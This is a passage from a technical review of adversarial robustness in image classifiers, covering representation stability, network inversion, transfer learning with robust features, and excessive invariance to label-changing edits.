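A more serious gap in the argument is that it concerns the representation, while ordinary adversarial training protects the label. Terzi and colleagues prove that a linear readout is no more sensitive overall than the representation it reads, so a stable representation gives stable labels. But the representation can change a lot while the label stays the same. In the nine-class network, an attack could move it a long way in the 2,039 directions that the readout ignores. The argument applies better to Croce's label-free training of embeddings.

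In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared the two kinds of stability in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They trained 45 of the networks against one of three single-step attacks each. They measured how far an attack moved the penultimate representation, relative to the typical distance between two images. The type of network that lost the least accuracy under the attack it was trained against also had the representations that moved most, averaged over the three attacks at medium and higher strengths.

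Much of this contrast arises because that type of network was trained against a weak attack. At the same nominal strength, the weak attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while the strongest attack lowered it by 23.2. Under the strongest attack at its highest setting, networks trained against that attack were more accurate and more stable than those trained against the weak one. Still, in that test, training against the weak attack reduced the movement of the representation by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%.

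The formula for effective information also has a problem, because it assumes that the images that could have produced a given representation cluster around a single image. When a layer has far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, this comes close to assuming the invertibility that Terzi and colleagues want to explain. If $x$ can vary in all 150,528 directions, most eigenvalues are zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The formula makes more sense if $x$ varies only in the far fewer ways that photographs differ.

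The theory thus offers a reason why a network can be invertible and still lose accuracy. It does not predict that robust networks will be easier to invert than standard ones, because standard networks can also keep details that their classifiers ignore. Terzi and colleagues' pictures suggest that the search also matters. They inverted robust ResNet-18 networks trained at several radii and found that an intermediate radius worked best. They say that the network is not regular enough for the search to succeed at smaller radii, and that details start to disappear at larger ones.

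### Effective images and a faster search

Terzi and colleagues use the same noise to make "effective images", which are meant to show what the classifier uses. In their definition, they add noise to the weights when computing the target's representation, then search for an image that matches the result. The algorithm they list instead adds new noise at every step when computing the current image's representation. In both versions, the noise should prevent the search from recovering details that the classifier doesn't use. They also note that robust features are not always good ones. For example, CIFAR-10 has so little variety that the colour green is strongly associated with the class "frog".

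These pictures depend on the noise level, which the researcher chooses. More noise removes more detail, so an effective image can't show a sharp boundary between what the classifier uses and what it ignores.

A variation on this method improved ordinary inversion by perturbing the weights once, before the search begins, and using the perturbed network throughout. The target representation still comes from the original network. The search converged in about 200 steps instead of 8,000, and the images looked much better. Terzi and colleagues suggest that noise helps the search escape local minima early on. But the noise is fixed before the first step, so it can't move the search out of a minimum partway through. It slightly changes the function being minimized, and it is unclear why the new function should be easier to minimize.

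The target representations were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the search. Inversion quality is therefore an unreliable way to rank representations.

### Do robust features work for other tasks?

Using features for a new task tests more directly whether they are general. In transfer learning, researchers adapt a network trained on one dataset to another dataset. They can freeze nearly all of the network and train a new linear readout, which tests the existing features, or they can retrain every weight.

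Terzi and colleagues did both with a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one trained on ImageNet at a radius of 3. The table shows the percentage of test images each network labelled correctly, with the robust network first. For the first column of results, they retrained only the readout and the normalization layer before it.

| New dataset | New readout only (robust / standard) | All weights retrained (robust / standard) |
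|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 76.9 / 50.5 | 96.9 / 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9 / 64.5 | 87.3 / 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 / 84.7 | 98.0 / 97.1 |
| Aircraft models | 33.8 / 36.7 | 67.2 / 71.3 |
| Car models | 40.5 / 50.1 | 87.5 / 89.4 |
| Indoor scenes | 63.1 / 72.8 | 72.1 / 76.9 |
| Bird species | 35.9 / 53.6 | 51.5 / 64.3 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 66.3 / 88.4 | 76.2 / 83.3 |

The robust features are much better for house numbers and much worse for dog breeds. Retraining all the weights nearly eliminates the robust network's advantage on house numbers but leaves it seven points behind on dogs. The dog result is a special case because Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so both networks may have trained on some of the test photographs. That would help the network that fits ImageNet better.

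Terzi and colleagues explain the pattern by the distance between datasets, which they estimated as how much change it would take to turn one into another. The robust network's advantage grew with this distance. However, the datasets nearest to ImageNet by this measure are also the ones that require fine distinctions, such as between two similar birds. A robust network might do badly on them because it ignores fine detail, regardless of their distance from ImageNet.

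Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found evidence for this second explanation. They trained ImageNet networks at many radii and chose the best radius for each of 12 new datasets, using separate random seeds for the choice and the final test. When they retrained only the readout, the robust networks matched or beat the standard ones on all 12 datasets. In classifying types of aircraft, the robust network scored 44.2% and the standard one 38.5%, reversing Terzi's result. The best radius was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets.

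CIFAR images are tiny, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads every detail over many pixels, and hiding a detail takes a larger change. To test whether this explains why the best radius differs between datasets, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best radii then became similar. Terzi's fixed radius of 3 was probably too large for aircraft and birds.

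These results support the claim that some robustness makes features more useful, but they provide less support for invertibility as the reason. Engstrom's inversions come from networks trained at a radius of 3.0, and learned decoders for AlexNet worked best at a training radius of about 2, whereas accuracy on most of Salman's transfer tasks peaked at a few tenths. The networks that are easiest to invert are therefore probably not the ones with the most useful features. A direct test would score inversions at each of Salman's radii and compare the scores with transfer accuracy.

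Accuracy on the original task also matters. Among six architectures trained at a radius of 3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after transfer rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy ($R^2 = 0.97$). Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained to ignore texture, which transferred less well than robust ones on every dataset. The usefulness of robust features therefore comes from something more specific than learning to ignore some part of the input.

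### Changes that robust networks wrongly ignore

Adversarial training goes wrong if it teaches the network to ignore a change that alters what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the closest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results.

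When each pixel value could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, people gave a new label to 21% of the automatically altered digits. On these digits, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Training at larger radii made this problem worse.

The clearest case is a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel value could make it give a wrong label. The guarantee held, but it counted the original label as correct even when the changes had turned the digit into a different one. On digits altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

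Such a network can still do well on the test set because few digits in the dataset lie between two classes, so robust but superficial features are enough. For example, Tramèr and colleagues mention that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in this dataset, and it survives large changes to the image. Shifting and rotating the digits during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

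This is less likely at the radius usually used on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, over six times Engstrom's training radius of 3.0. Small, faint objects are more at risk, because a change of length 3.0 can shift 300 pixels by 0.1 in each colour. That is enough to erase a patch about 17 pixels wide that differs from its background by that amount. Training at this radius could make a network insensitive to such a patch, even when the patch is the object people would name.

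These experiments test the network's labels, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that they imply nothing about its earlier layers. A robust network might still label an image "3" after someone has turned the 3 into a 5, even though its representation records the new strokes. Inverting that representation would then return a 5. A faithful inversion therefore shows what the representation contains, but it can't show that the network uses this content to choose a label. The representation itself can also be too invariant, as when Nanda's adversarial search found images that looked different but had matching representations.

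### How varied are the images assigned to a class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including those that mean nothing to people. To sample them, they started from random noise and changed the image until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They measured the variety of the resulting images with the participation ratio:

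$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class gave about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values. But even the most robust were far above the level of photographs, and their samples began to match human perception only for the classes with the lowest values.

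Salvatore and colleagues interpret $d$ as the dimension of the set of images that the network assigns to the class. Strictly, that set always has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio describes only the images that the search finds. On a standard network, the search can stop close to the noise it started from, so the samples vary about as much as the noise does. In a test on CLIP, a caption of random letters gave about the same $d$ as captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". On a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which lowers $d$, but the network may assign many other images to the class that the search never finds.

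A lower value is also compatible with the fault that Tramèr and colleagues found. Robust training can stop a network from labelling noise as a cat but also make it keep the label "cat" after someone changes the animal in a real photograph. A search that starts from noise would reveal only the first effect.
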